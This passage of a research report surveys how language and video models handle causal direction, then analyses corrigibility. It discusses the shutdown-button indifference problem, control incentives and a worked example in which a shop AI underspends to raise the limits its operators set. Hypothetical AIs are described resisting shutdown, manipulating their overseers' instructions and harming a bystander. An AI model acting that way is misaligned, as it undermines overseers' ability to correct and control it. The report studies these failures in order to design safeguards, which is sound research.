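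In theory there should be no gap, because a passage has the same probability whether it is read forwards or backwards. For example, suppose we pick one of the 81 products of two numbers from 1 to 9 at random and get 3 × 4 = 12. Reading forwards, the 3 has probability 1/9, the 4 has probability 1/9, and the 12 is then certain, so the probabilities multiply to 1/81. Reading backwards, the last digit is 2 with probability 12/81, the digit before it is 1 with probability 4/12, the second factor is 4 with probability 1/4, and the first factor is then certain, which also gives 1/81. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* that this holds for any fixed order, even a scrambled one.

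A learner with limited computing power may still find one direction harder. Papadopoulos and colleagues trained models on pairs of prime numbers below 100,000, each pair followed by its product. A perfect predictor would have a total loss of 17.64 per line in either direction. The forward model, which had to multiply, reached a loss of 22.2, while the backward model, which had to factor, reached 30.2 and learned less than one bit about the larger prime from the product.

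Ordinary text rarely requires factoring, so Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest a milder version of the same problem. Suppose you make a second list of numbers from the differences between neighbours in a first list. Each difference depends on only two numbers, but to recover a number from the first list you may have to add up many differences. They conjecture that people can teach each other a new way of speaking only if the change is simple when read forwards. Because such a change is usually more complicated backwards, languages would come to favour forward prediction. Their experiments with artificial languages support this mechanism but don't test how real languages developed.

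Luo and colleagues criticise several earlier comparisons, including the one by Papadopoulos and colleagues, partly for retraining the program that divides text into tokens on reversed text. Papadopoulos and colleagues did that only as an extra check. Luo and colleagues then trained 27 models of their own on neuroscience papers, avoiding the problems they had identified, and still found a small forward advantage that grew with model size.

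### Is the training objective blind to direction?

Sahasrabudhe (2025) argues in *Reversal Invariance* that next-token training is "direction-blind", partly because a perfect predictor would have the same average loss on a text and its reversal. This is compatible with the measured gap, because a limited learner can still have different losses in the two directions.

Sahasrabudhe also predicts that matched models trained on normal and reversed text will have indistinguishable learning curves. The proof reverses both the text and the mask that controls which tokens the network can use, so the network predicts the same tokens from the same context as before, with only the positions renumbered. The proof therefore doesn't cover a model that predicts ordinary text backwards, and the experiments above count against the prediction.

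A training objective that treats both directions alike can also produce a model that treats them differently. *Stochastic Thermodynamics for Autoregressive Generative Models* (2026) points out that a model trained on ordinary English gives an extremely low probability to "book a is This", the reverse of "This is a book".

Neither result reveals much about causal direction. Forward and backward models read the same sentences about cats and broken vases, and either could learn that cats break vases. *LEDOM* (2025) describes a model trained to predict backwards and attributes the model's higher loss to the forward causal structure of language. According to the paper, earlier words are on average more informative about each token than later ones. That claim can't be true for a perfect predictor, for the same reason that both readings of 3 × 4 = 12 give 1/81.

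The gap was more than three times as large in French as in English, though French and English speakers presumably write about much the same causes and effects. This suggests the gap depends heavily on how a language arranges its words, although causal structure might still make one direction easier to compute.

### What does a probe detect?

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a network's internal activity to test what information that activity contains. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) uses one to compare models' internal activity with their answers to yes-or-no causal questions. In 80 of the questions, the stated evidence contradicts common sense, for example by implying that smoking prevents lung cancer. Ding and Zhang trained the probe on questions that agree with common sense, then applied it unchanged to these 80.

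Ding and Zhang tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and one 7-billion-parameter model each from Mistral and DeepSeek. In every model, the probe recovered the evidence-supported answer at least 96.9 percent of the time, while the models' stated answers were right only 35 to 52.5 percent of the time. They conclude that models can encode a causal direction that they fail to express.

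They then tested whether Qwen2.5-7B uses this information:

- **Erasure.** They found the component of the activity that differed most between each question and a version with the opposite answer. Removing it reduced the difference between the model's responses to the two versions by 96.3 percent. Removing a component found in the same way from nonsense questions reduced it by 31.7 percent, and removing a random component had almost no effect.
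- **Patching.** They took 42 questions that the model got wrong and replaced its activity with activity from similar questions that it got right. It then answered 24 of the 42 correctly, compared with 13 when they used activity from random questions. Adjusting only the single component did not reliably change the answers.

The patching result is weaker than it looks. Ding and Zhang replaced all the activity at the last token after the final layer, which the model uses to produce its answer. This seems to copy the other question's answer, so the 24 successes may only reflect how often the two questions had the same correct answer. The erasure result is better evidence that the component affects the answer, but the component could do so without representing causal direction.

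The probe may be detecting something other than causal direction. "Smoking causes lung cancer" and "smoking prevents lung cancer" both imply an arrow from smoking to cancer, so swapping "causes" for "prevents" can change the answer from yes to no without reversing the arrow. Ding and Zhang describe some of their paired questions as differing by such a swap, and others as asking whether the effect causes the cause. A probe could succeed on the second kind by detecting how the question is arranged, and they acknowledge that their direction label is partly confounded with the question's format. They also seem to have scored the probe on 160 prompts, including the reversed versions, but the model's stated answers on only 80.

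Ding and Zhang therefore rely more on a controlled set of questions that separates direct causes from common causes, mere correlations and misleading causal wording. In Qwen2.5-14B, the probe and the model's stated answers were both right on every question, so there was no gap between them to explain. When Ding and Zhang left two of the six question types out of the probe's training, its accuracy on one of them fell to 8.3 percent, while the model still answered every question correctly. The probe had evidently not found what the model was using to answer. These questions also mainly test whether a direct causal link exists, rather than its direction.

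Ding and Zhang also tested direction explicitly. Qwen2.5-7B was right 98.8 percent of the time when it had to choose between an arrow from the first variable to the second and the reverse, but only 26.3 percent when asked whether the first caused the second. Ding and Zhang blame the yes-or-no format, but they counted "yes" as correct, and "no" is a sensible answer if smoking prevents cancer in the story. The arrow from smoking to cancer also agrees with common sense, so choosing it doesn't show that the model would accept evidence for an unfamiliar direction.

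### Finding links and orienting them

Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026), in *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, tested 12 open models, including versions of Qwen3, Gemma 4 and Llama 3.3, against six published causal graphs. They gave each model two variables, usually with some description, and asked whether the first directly causes the second. When the published arrow ran the other way, the models said yes 36.0 percent of the time. In 84.6 percent of these mistakes, they reported at least 80 percent confidence.

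Much of this reflects a general tendency to report causes, because the models also answered yes for 28.2 percent of pairs with neither a reversed arrow nor an indirect link. But asking about both directions in a single question did not remove the errors. Larger models did better on some graphs, though not on the largest, which has 186 variables with code-like names.

Models seem to do better when they are told that a link exists and only have to decide its direction. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) reports that, on every network tested, a language model was more accurate at orienting links than at judging whether they existed. On one network, it judged correctly whether a link existed only 43.9 percent of the time. Some of its mistakes were plausible, such as the claim that a kinked breathing tube could affect blood flow through the lungs.

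These tests compare models with published causal graphs, often about familiar subjects, so they are reasonable evidence of whether models reproduce human causal knowledge, but not of whether models could find causal direction in a new system.

### The same questions for people and models

Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, gave more than 20 models the same 11 kinds of question that 48 university students had answered in an earlier experiment. Each question asked for a probability in a situation where two independent causes can produce the same effect, such as a burglar and a cat that can each set off an alarm. The questions state the causal direction, so they test whether models can reason correctly from it, not whether they can discover it.

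The two causes should be independent until the effect is known. Finding one cause should then make the other less likely, a pattern called explaining away. For example, once the alarm has sounded, the probability of a burglar is 1 if there is no cat and 1/2 if there is a cat.

The students' answers dropped by only about 0.1. The students also tended to treat the two causes as related before they knew about the effect. Most models showed stronger explaining away and treated the causes as independent. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so consistently, even when Dettki and colleagues replaced the variable names with random strings or added irrelevant text. Many other models became more consistent when asked to reason step by step.

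Most of these models followed the stated graph more closely than people did, so their judgements differed from people's. The students weren't necessarily wrong, because the questions didn't specify any probabilities and the students seem to have allowed for unmentioned causes. If a passing lorry could also set off the alarm, the absence of a cat would no longer prove there was a burglar, and the drop would be smaller.

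The results also depend on the model and the graph. An earlier study, *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (2025), compared four models. GPT-4o and Claude 3 showed at least some explaining away, but GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro did not. *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (2025) cites 2024 research in which models reproduced human biases about chains and common causes.

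Newer models do not always score higher on causal questions. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) tested five models on 454 short cases selected by experts. On the paper's Safety measure, GPT-4 Turbo scored 75 percent on the highest level of question, while the newer GPT-5.2 scored 20 percent.

### Order of mention

People use the order in which events happen as a cue to causation, but events can be mentioned in a different order. In *ExpliCa*, Miliani, Auriemma and colleagues (2025) joined 600 pairs of sentences with "then", "after", "so" and "because", in both orders. For example, "the coffee was bitter" could come before or after "the child spit the coffee out". Fifteen native speakers rated how acceptable each combination was, and the researchers compared seven models with these ratings.

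GPT-4o was the most accurate, averaging 72 percent in its best setting. Most models did best when the cause came first and "so" joined the sentences. They did worse with "because", which puts the effect first, and often treated "then" as "so", mistaking a sequence for a cause. The experiment did not include reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives*, tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B on longer stories. In one, an art exhibition leads to a wine tasting, which leads to a charity fundraiser. The backward version mentions the fundraiser first and says it was possible because of the wine tasting, which resulted from the exhibition. The causal direction is explicit in both versions, and human readers who had not seen the answers recovered the correct order in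 98 percent of 100 sampled stories.

The models did very well on forward stories but worse on backward ones, where they often took the event mentioned first to be the cause. Longer stories made this worse, and asking for step-by-step reasoning didn't help much. But when Yamin and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write out the whole causal graph and took the answers directly from it, the answers were as accurate for backward stories as for forward ones. The improvement disappeared when they gave the model both its graph and the story and asked it to answer. This is better evidence than the probe study that a model can recover the right arrows without using them in its answers.

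Models can also mistake temporal order for causal direction when the order of mention gives no clue. *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference* (2024) describes training Llama 2 models on statements about which of two events came first, with the order of mention randomised. The models still inferred too often that the earlier event caused the later one, and larger models did so more often. Further training could correct this mistake.

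Smaller changes in wording affect models' answers too. *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (2025) reports that putting the effect before the cause made some models much less accurate, especially when the text only implied the causal link. In *Assessing LLM Reasoning Through Implicit Causal Chain Discovery in Climate Discourse* (2025), models usually gave consistent answers to "Does X cause Y?" and "Is Y caused by X?" when the questions had the causal direction right, but were much less consistent when the questions reversed it.

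*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) suggests a possible reason for this sensitivity. It reports that models internally locate the facts in a text by their order of mention, and that changing that location changes the answer. The finding concerns stated facts in general, so it doesn't show that the same mechanism produces causal errors.

The most recent test concerns which event happened first, not which caused the other. *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) covers GPT-6-Luna and models from the DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen families. GPT-6-Luna's accuracy was 43.6 percent when a story presented two events in the order they happened and 28.2 percent when it reversed them. But reversal had no statistically significant effect in any of the four models once the analysis adjusted for the distance between the sentences and for which answer was correct. None of the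 causal tests above includes GPT-6-Luna or a later OpenAI model.

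## Do video models know which way events run?

A film normally shows events in the order they happened, whereas a story can mention an effect before its cause. Researchers can therefore test whether a video model is sensitive to that order by playing clips backwards. A reversed clip contains the same frames as the original, so no single frame shows which way the clip is playing. The viewer has to notice changes across frames, such as smoke gathering into a chimney or spilt water rising into a jug.

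Passing this test shows that a model is sensitive to temporal order, but not that it encodes which events cause which. A viewer could notice that a film of a barometer and a storm was running backwards and still believe that the falling needle causes the storm.

### How well people do

In *Ready to detect a reversal of time's arrow*, Hanyu, Watanabe and Kitazawa (2023) showed ten people 360 three-second clips of everyday scenes. Each person saw every clip once forwards and once backwards, on different days, and judged its direction as quickly as possible. They were wrong about 9 percent of the forward clips and 39 percent of the reversed ones, because they tended to assume a clip was running forwards. All ten people judged 66 of the clips correctly in both directions. The group judged another 63 clips correctly half the time or less.

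The easy clips mostly showed people, animals or vehicles moving forwards, objects falling, material scattering, or someone's hands dividing something or adding to it. Many of the hard ones showed back-and-forth motion, which looks much the same in either direction. In one easy clip, a boy lifts a bucket and slams it into a puddle. People took 2.3 seconds on average to recognise the forward version, but 0.9 seconds to spot the reversal.

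### Models that answer questions about video

In *Which Way Does Time Flow?*, Matta, Pereira and colleagues (2025) used 212 of these clips to test video-language models, which take in video and text and answer in text. They left out back-and-forth motion and kept clips on which people had largely agreed. People judged 89.2 percent of the forward and reversed versions correctly. Most models scored close to 50 percent, which is chance. With standard settings, the best was OpenAI's GPT-4.1 at 60.1 percent. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 61.1 percent when set to reason briefly, and did slightly worse when it reasoned for longer.

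The human score is somewhat inflated, because Matta and colleagues chose the clips partly by how well the same ten people had judged them. Across all 360 clips, those people averaged about 76 percent. But this selection doesn't explain why models struggled with clips as simple as a falling object. A shortage of frames doesn't explain it either, since GPT-4.1 scored only 60.6 percent when it received all 30 frames per second instead of four. Many models mostly answered "forward" regardless of the clip, and GPT-4o gave that answer for 87 percent of clips. Training two small Qwen models on up to 5,000 labelled examples made them answer "backward" more often but left their accuracy near chance.

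All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and at least one newer system has closed the gap. In *Tracing the Arrow of Time*, Han, Cheng and colleagues (2026) built a model that scored 98.1 percent on the same test. They connected a video encoder, which turns frames into numerical representations, to a language model, and included forward and reversed clips in the training. Without those clips, the same design scored 50.7 percent. Some of the training clips came from the same collection as the test clips, but a similar model that learned direction from a different collection still scored 95.1 percent, which suggests that it learned something general about how events unfold.

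A model that is right 98.1 percent of the time is more accurate than the average participant and must disagree with them on at least 8.9 percent of clips. It would therefore do less well on a test of whether it makes the same judgements as people, including the same mistakes.

Han and colleagues also investigated why earlier models failed. They trained probes on several encoders without altering the encoders. Probes on two versions of V-JEPA, an encoder that processes frames jointly, identified the direction of 85.0 and 88.8 percent of clips. Probes on encoders that process frames mainly one at a time did no better than chance. The direction could also be lost in the connection to the language model. A common design that compresses the whole clip into a fixed number of tokens lost it, while a simpler one that kept the time steps separate preserved it.

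*Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues, 2026) tests 12 models and argues that some of them encode the direction of a reversed clip but then override it and answer according to how events normally go. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a probe could recover the relevant information from the encoder, but its accuracy fell to chance in the late layers of the language model. This seems to conflict with Han and colleagues' result, in which a probe on a Qwen2.5-VL encoder was right only 50.7 percent of the time. The two studies used different probes and clips, which may explain the difference, but it is not yet clear where this model loses information about direction.

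### Training that rewards sensitivity to reversal

Ordinary video tests give developers little reason to fix the problem. In *Seeing the Arrow of Time in Large Multimodal Models*, Xue, Luo and Grauman (2025) reversed or shuffled the frames in eight standard tests and found that a leading model's scores often barely fell.

Their training method, ArrowRL, rewards a model when its answer is close to a reference answer and different from its own answer to the reversed clip. Suppose a woman places cheese on a table, and the model describes the reversed clip as someone picking cheese up. The description "placing cheese on a table" then gets a higher reward than "arranging cheese", which would fit either direction. If the model's answer to the reversed clip closely matches the reference answer, direction probably doesn't matter for that question, so the method drops the reward for being different.

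The gains in telling forwards from backwards were much larger for Qwen2-VL-7B than for the newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B. On two sets of clips, Qwen2-VL-7B improved from 50.0 to 69.1 percent and from 51.6 to 72.6 percent, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained only 1.4 and 3.2 points. Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved more, by 9.2 points, on questions whose answers depend on direction.

*ArrowGEV* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses reversed video to train models to find when an event happens. Suppose a model places an event between seconds 2 and 5 of a ten-second clip. In the reversed clip, those frames run from second 5 to second 8. If the event is "a man picks up a glass", the reversed clip shows him putting it down, so the method rewards the model for not choosing seconds 5 to 8. If the event is "a ball is on the table", the method rewards the model for choosing them. A language model sorts events into these two kinds,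 so the training also passes on distinctions that people make in words.

### Surprise in video generators

Many video generators are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise that developers have added to real videos. A larger error in predicting the noise roughly means that the model treats the video as less probable. Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *YoCausal*, used this error as a measure of surprise, much as researchers use how long infants look at a reversed film. They added identical noise to the forward and reversed versions of 1,232 real clips and compared the errors of 13 open generators, using two scores:

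- The **Reverse Surprise Index** (RSI) is the percentage of clips for which the error is larger on the reversed version. Chance is 50 percent.
- The **Causality Cognition Index** (CCI) is the RSI for clips with a visible cause and effect, such as a hammer breaking a vase, minus the RSI for other clips, such as a car cruising along a road.

People judged which version of each clip was reversed, and Xie and colleagues scored their answers in the same way.

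| | RSI, all clips | RSI, cause and effect | RSI, other clips | CCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 79.08% | 85.09% | 76.42% | 8.67 |
| LTX-Video-2B | 58.86% | 57.95% | 58.15% | −0.20 |
| LTX-Video-13B | 56.48% | 54.65% | 58.97% | −4.32 |
| Wan2.1-14B | 53.24% | 54.80% | 48.89% | 5.91 |
| Wan2.1-1.3B | 45.51% | 46.92% | 41.56% | 5.36 |

The two LTX models had the highest RSI of any generator, but reversing a clip with a clear cause raised their measured surprise no more often than reversing any other clip. Xie and colleagues conclude that a model can perceive the direction of time without understanding causality.

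A high CCI is harder to interpret. Wan2.1-1.3B had a higher error on the forward version for most clips of both kinds, yet its CCI is more than 60 percent of the human one. Xie and colleagues warn that the CCI is unreliable when the RSI is low. On one set of everyday clips, another generator, HunyuanVideo, had an RSI of 25.8 percent. A model that ignored direction would score about 50 percent, so the error must depend on something other than how plausible the events are.

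The two groups of clips may also differ in more than causation. A breaking vase has a clear cause, but it is also unusually irreversible, and a generator might respond only to the irreversibility. Xie and colleagues checked that both groups contained similar amounts of motion, but this doesn't rule out that explanation. Human judgments give the scores some independent support. When people compared videos made by the 13 generators and judged which showed more plausible causes and effects, their ranking agreed fairly well with one that combined the RSI and CCI.

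### Ice that doesn't melt

*Diagnosing Under-Development of Irreversible Processes in Video Generation* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined videos of processes such as rusting, melting and rotting made by seven generators. The study used an image-and-text model to measure how closely each frame matched a description such as "rusted metal".

Counting how often this reading goes backwards is nearly useless. About half of the steps go backwards if the readings are pure noise, and 44 percent still do if there is a strong real trend beneath the noise. A video in which nothing happens can also get a perfect score for never reversing.

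Xu and colleagues therefore measured whether the reading rose over time and whether it changed much. In real footage, the correlation between the reading and time averaged 0.40, and 35 percent of clips were nearly static. For the generators, the average correlation ranged from −0.12 to 0.16, and 90 to 100 percent of clips were nearly static. Nine people also rated how far each process advanced on a scale from 0 to 4, and their ratings averaged 2.75 for real footage and 0.99 for generated videos. The generators mostly failed by barely showing the process, so their videos are poor evidence that the models have its direction backwards. The generators included CogVideoX-2b, which came out in 2024, and newer ones may do better.

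### Predicting without pixels

V-JEPA models learn by hiding part of a video and predicting an abstract representation of the missing part instead of its pixels. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) compares V-JEPA models with VideoMAEv2, which reconstructs pixels, and VideoPrism, which learns partly by matching videos with text. The paper measures how similar each model's representation of a clip is to its representation of the same clip reversed. A similarity of 1 would mean that reversing the clip made no difference to the representation.

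Low similarity could mean only that reversal scrambles the representation, so the researchers also trained a classifier on each model's representations to name the action in a clip. When reversal changed the classifier's answer, they checked whether the new answer was the opposite action, such as closing a fridge instead of opening it.

| Model | Similarity, kitchen clips | Similarity, clips of hands and objects | Changed answers that became the opposite action (kitchen clips) |
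|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 77% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 61% |
| VideoPrism | 0.85 | 0.85 | 43% |

More training data doesn't seem to explain V-JEPA 2's sensitivity. The original V-JEPA learned from about one eleventh as many clips and had almost the same similarities, 0.37 and 0.39. The models still differ in other ways, such as image resolution and clip length, so Alrasheed and colleagues conclude only that the results are consistent with an effect of the training method.

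They then gave each model an identical add-on that predicted the results of a simulated robot's actions, and used it to plan how to open a drawer or close a door. The V-JEPA models succeeded almost every time, while the other two failed most of the time. Planning is closer to causal knowledge than spotting a reversed clip is, because the planner has to predict the result of each possible action. But sensitivity to reversal can't fully explain the models' success, because the newer V-JEPA 2.1 was less sensitive than V-JEPA 2, with a similarity of 0.48 on the kitchen clips, yet planned better when the images were noisy or partly hidden.

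### Interventions and variables

Reversal tests can't detect causal knowledge when an event looks the same in both directions. In a Newton's cradle (the row of hanging steel balls often seen on desks), each collision has a cause and an effect, but a film of the cradle looks almost normal in reverse. Xie and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say they study visible causes and effects rather than interventions.

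Leaving out interventions is the more serious gap. To test whether a generator treats the barometer as a cause of storms, researchers would have to show it a video of someone forcing the needle down and see whether it predicts a storm. Of the experiments above, only the robot planning comes close to such a test, and it covers only the robot's own actions. As with the transition models that Richens and colleagues studied, accurate predictions of what those actions do may not reveal which of the other variables affect each other.

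The researchers also chose the variables. They trained probes on the labels "forward" and "backward", decided which actions count as opposites, and measured rust by how well a frame matched a phrase. A good score shows that a model's representation contains enough information to draw these distinctions, but the model itself may not divide a scene into glasses, hands and fridge doors. A classifier can often recover familiar quantities from a representation that mixes them together.

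The frames a model receives affect which events it can put in order. Han and colleagues built a model that receives 16 frames of each video, however long the video is, and they describe a mistake it made because the decisive moment fell between two frames.

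## What would a different causal direction do to corrigibility?

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, gave corrigibility a four-part definition. A corrigible AI:

- tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
- doesn't try to manipulate or deceive them;
- tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the fault;
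- preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it changes itself or builds other systems.

The usual worry is that an AI with almost any goal has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it can achieve more if it keeps running. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) replies that an AI may have several goals, and that some, such as respecting what people want, could outweigh this reason.

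The definition of corrigibility depends on causal direction. Carey (2024) points out in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* that calling a system controllable presumably means that its overseer's instructions affect what it does. Manipulation is an effect in the other direction, from the AI's behavior to people's instructions.

### Indifference to the shutdown button

Soares and colleagues consider an AI that acts once, sees whether its programmers press a shutdown button, and then acts again. If nobody presses the button, the AI's utility is U_N, which measures success at its normal task. If somebody does, its utility is U_S, which rewards shutting down, plus a correction f that depends on its first action, a:

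f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed; a] − E[U_S | pressed; a]

E means the expected value. The correction makes the AI expect the same utility whether or not somebody presses the button, which is meant to remove any reason for it to cause or prevent a press.

Soares and colleagues show that this can go wrong. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the AI if it lands heads and 0 if tails. An AI that just watches expects 5. But if it builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads. The expected value of U_N given no press is then 10, and the correction makes a press worth 10 too, so the AI builds the arm.

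The formula goes wrong because it treats an unpressed button as evidence about the coin. Soares and colleagues suggested that counterfactual reasoning might help. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes a later method of this kind, called causal indifference. The AI looks for a plan that does well both when someone intervenes to prevent a shutdown instruction and when someone intervenes to give one. Forcing the button to stay unpressed leaves the coin fair, so the arm is worth no more than watching.

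This repair works only if the arrow in the AI's model runs from the coin to the button. If it ran from the button to the coin, the AI would conclude that keeping the button unpressed guarantees heads, and it would again value the arm at 10. Neither paper discusses this case, but it follows from the calculation. The AI would probably correct this false belief if it saw people force the button.

### Causal influence diagrams

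*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) uses causal influence diagrams to work out which variables an AI might benefit from controlling. These are causal graphs with three kinds of node: decision nodes for what the AI chooses, utility nodes for what it tries to maximise, and chance nodes (called structure nodes in the paper) for everything else. An arrow from a variable into a decision node means the AI can observe that variable before it chooses.

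An AI has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if its influence on X matters to the utility it can expect. To check, one takes the AI's best decision and asks whether its expected utility would change if X alone behaved as though the AI had decided differently. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with a single decision allows such an incentive exactly when it contains a directed path

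decision → … → X → … → utility.

The AI can have the incentive only if such a path exists. Even then, whether it has the incentive depends on the model's numerical values. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves a related result, that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a path of this kind runs through that outcome.

Everitt and colleagues apply the test to a system that recommends posts and tries to maximise clicks. The posts affect users' opinions, which affect what they click on, so the system might get more clicks by making their opinions more extreme and therefore more predictable. The designers could instead reward it for the clicks predicted by a separate model of users' original opinions, so that changing users' opinions would not increase its reward.

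A more general method is to have the AI ignore any effect that passes through a chosen variable. *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (Taylor, 2016) formalised this idea, which came from Chris Olah. For example, an AI that maximised its reward while ignoring its effect on the program that calculates the reward would have no reason to rewrite that program.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) extends the method to decisions over many steps. In one example, an AI is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts, and a person is blocking the short path. The long path earns 1 point and the short path 10, so an ordinary AI pushes the person into a river. An AI with a path-specific objective calculates its reward as if the person will stay where they are, so it takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident,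 it takes the short path.

Removing the incentive to affect something doesn't remove the effect. In a simulated recommendation system, the method slowed the change in users' preferences, but even random recommendations changed them somewhat, because the simulated users came to like whatever they saw. Carey uses a separate term, impact incentives, that also covers such side effects.

### Instructions and conduct

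All these methods start from a diagram, but operators and an AI might have different diagrams of the same process. The following example, invented for this report, shows how.

An AI buys stock for a shop and tries to maximise profit. Each morning the operators set a limit on what it can spend that day. Every £10 it spends earns £1 of profit. If it spends the full limit, the operators set the same limit the next morning. If it leaves a fifth unspent, they take this as a sign of good judgement and raise the limit by half.

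If the operators change the limit, that day's spending changes. If spending falls for another reason, such as a supplier running out of stock, the limit they set that morning stays the same. So their diagram is limit → spending → profit, or more generally **instructions → conduct**.

The AI chooses how much to spend and sees the next limit follow. In its causal diagram, spending affects profit both directly and through the limit (spending → limit → profit). More generally, the diagram shows the AI's conduct affecting its instructions (conduct → instructions).

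Spending is the AI's decision, so the operators' diagram has no path from the decision to the limit. It therefore shows no incentive to steer instructions. The AI's diagram has a path from spending through the limit to profit, so an incentive is possible. The figures for two days show that it exists if the limit starts at £100 and the AI spends everything it can on Tuesday:

| Monday's spending | Monday's profit | Tuesday's limit | Tuesday's profit | Total profit |
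|---|---|---|---|---|
| £100 | £10 | £100 | £10 | £20 |
| £80 | £8 | £150 | £15 | £23 |

The AI does best by spending £80 on Monday. If Tuesday's limit were £100 regardless of what it spent on Monday, spending £80 would earn £18 in total and spending £100 would earn £20. The AI therefore spends less only because doing so changes its instructions.

Both diagrams are accurate summaries of one longer chain:

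Monday's limit → Monday's spending → Tuesday's limit → Tuesday's spending

The operators' diagram covers the first and last arrows, and the AI's covers the middle one. Each diagram correctly predicts the effects of its owner's actions, much as both officials were right about average prices and wages. The arrows in both diagrams run forward in time, because "the limit" means the limit set before the spending in the operators' diagram and the limit set after it in the AI's.

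Suppose the developers use the operators' diagram to write a safeguard that makes the AI ignore any effect through "the limit". The safeguard calculates profit as if Monday's limit were fixed at £100. But the AI can't affect Monday's limit anyway, so spending £80 is still worth £23 to it. To remove the incentive, the safeguard would have to fix Tuesday's limit. Developers who trusted their diagram might not add a safeguard, because they would have concluded from the test that there was nothing to prevent.

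Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires the causal relationships to be known, and that changing relationships are hard to represent in diagrams. Like Farquhar and colleagues, and like Carey and Everitt, they use one diagram to describe the AI's situation. These limits and the earlier results about variables suggest that a safeguard could fail because the AI's diagram differs from its designers', but this is an inference, and none of these papers tests it on a trained AI.

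### Wrong arrows, missing variables and indifference

An AI can also undermine correction without having a causal arrow reversed, and the remedy depends on the cause.

If the AI's model has a causal arrow wrong, such as one from the button to the coin, better evidence about interventions should help. In the shop example, the AI's arrow is correct, and the designers need a better diagram.

The AI's model may instead lack the variable that a safeguard mentions. Suppose the shop's AI has learned that a day of modest spending tends to lead to a profitable day, but doesn't represent the limit separately. It would still spend £80, and an instruction to ignore effects through the limit wouldn't refer to anything in its model. The designers can also leave a variable out of their diagram. *Counterfactual control incentives* considers an AI that chooses opponents for people playing a game. A match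 might affect what players buy by teaching them about the game, so the post adds their knowledge to the diagram before analysing the AI's incentives again.

Finally, the AI may have the right variables and arrows but no incentive to act on them. Soares and colleagues imagine an AI that writes software for heavy construction machinery and could make the machinery stop when someone presses the shutdown button. They prove that an AI using their correction f would not do this if it meant giving up even a little utility. This holds even if U_S treats unstoppable machinery as a disaster, because the correction fully offsets the loss. The AI may already know that the machinery won't stop, so a better causal model wouldn't help. Causal indifference does help, because it has no such correction and the AI's plan must also do well by U_S when someone gives the shutdown instruction. Carey and Everitt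 note that causal indifference still gives the AI no incentive to keep people properly informed.

### Byrnes's argument

In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes (2026) doubts that corrigibility has a precise definition useful for building safe AI. He argues that people intuitively trace an action back to someone's free will and stop there, as if the will had no causes. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, people say that Bob manipulated Ahmed, because they trace the press back to what Bob wanted. Similarly, an AI seems corrigible if what happens traces back to its supervisor's will rather than to the AI acting through the supervisor.

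What people want has causes, including their biology, their circumstances and what others tell them, so there is no natural place to stop tracing causes back. Byrnes finds no principled line between manipulating people and advising them, since even a true fact can change what someone wants. He therefore thinks corrigibility is simple only within a confused picture of the world. He expects the concept to influence an AI less and less as the AI gets better at predicting people, because it will see their decisions as another thing its actions affect.

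Byrnes's argument translates easily into causal graphs, though he doesn't put it that way. The intuitive picture leaves out arrows into the supervisor's will that a more accurate graph would include. The operators' diagram of the shop likewise leaves out the arrows into the limit.

The path test doesn't rely on free will, but it can't separate advice from manipulation either. If an AI's goal is for people to understand a discovery, it gains by changing their beliefs. Under the test, it therefore has an incentive to control those beliefs, even if it says only true things. A safeguard that made the AI ignore its effects through people's beliefs would also remove its reason to explain things well. Byrnes rejects a similar proposal because he thinks an AI can't successfully explain something new and unintuitive unless it cares whether the listener understands.

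Some readers thought Byrnes had gone too far. One described deception without mentioning free will. In that description, one party says something false or misleading, the other predictably forms a false belief, and the first benefits when the second acts on it. Another reader argued that a general intelligence has to divide problems into parts, and that the processes working on those parts mustn't overwrite each other's goals, so some natural form of corrigibility probably exists, though the reader admitted that the argument doesn't show what form it takes. Byrnes answered that people manage this by keeping the larger goal in mind, and that their minds don't really consist of separate modules.

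The reply about deception seems right within its scope, since nobody needs a theory of free will to tell that an AI has disabled a button or lied about what it does. But Byrnes's argument is much stronger where an AI persuades people by telling them the truth.

### Possible remedies

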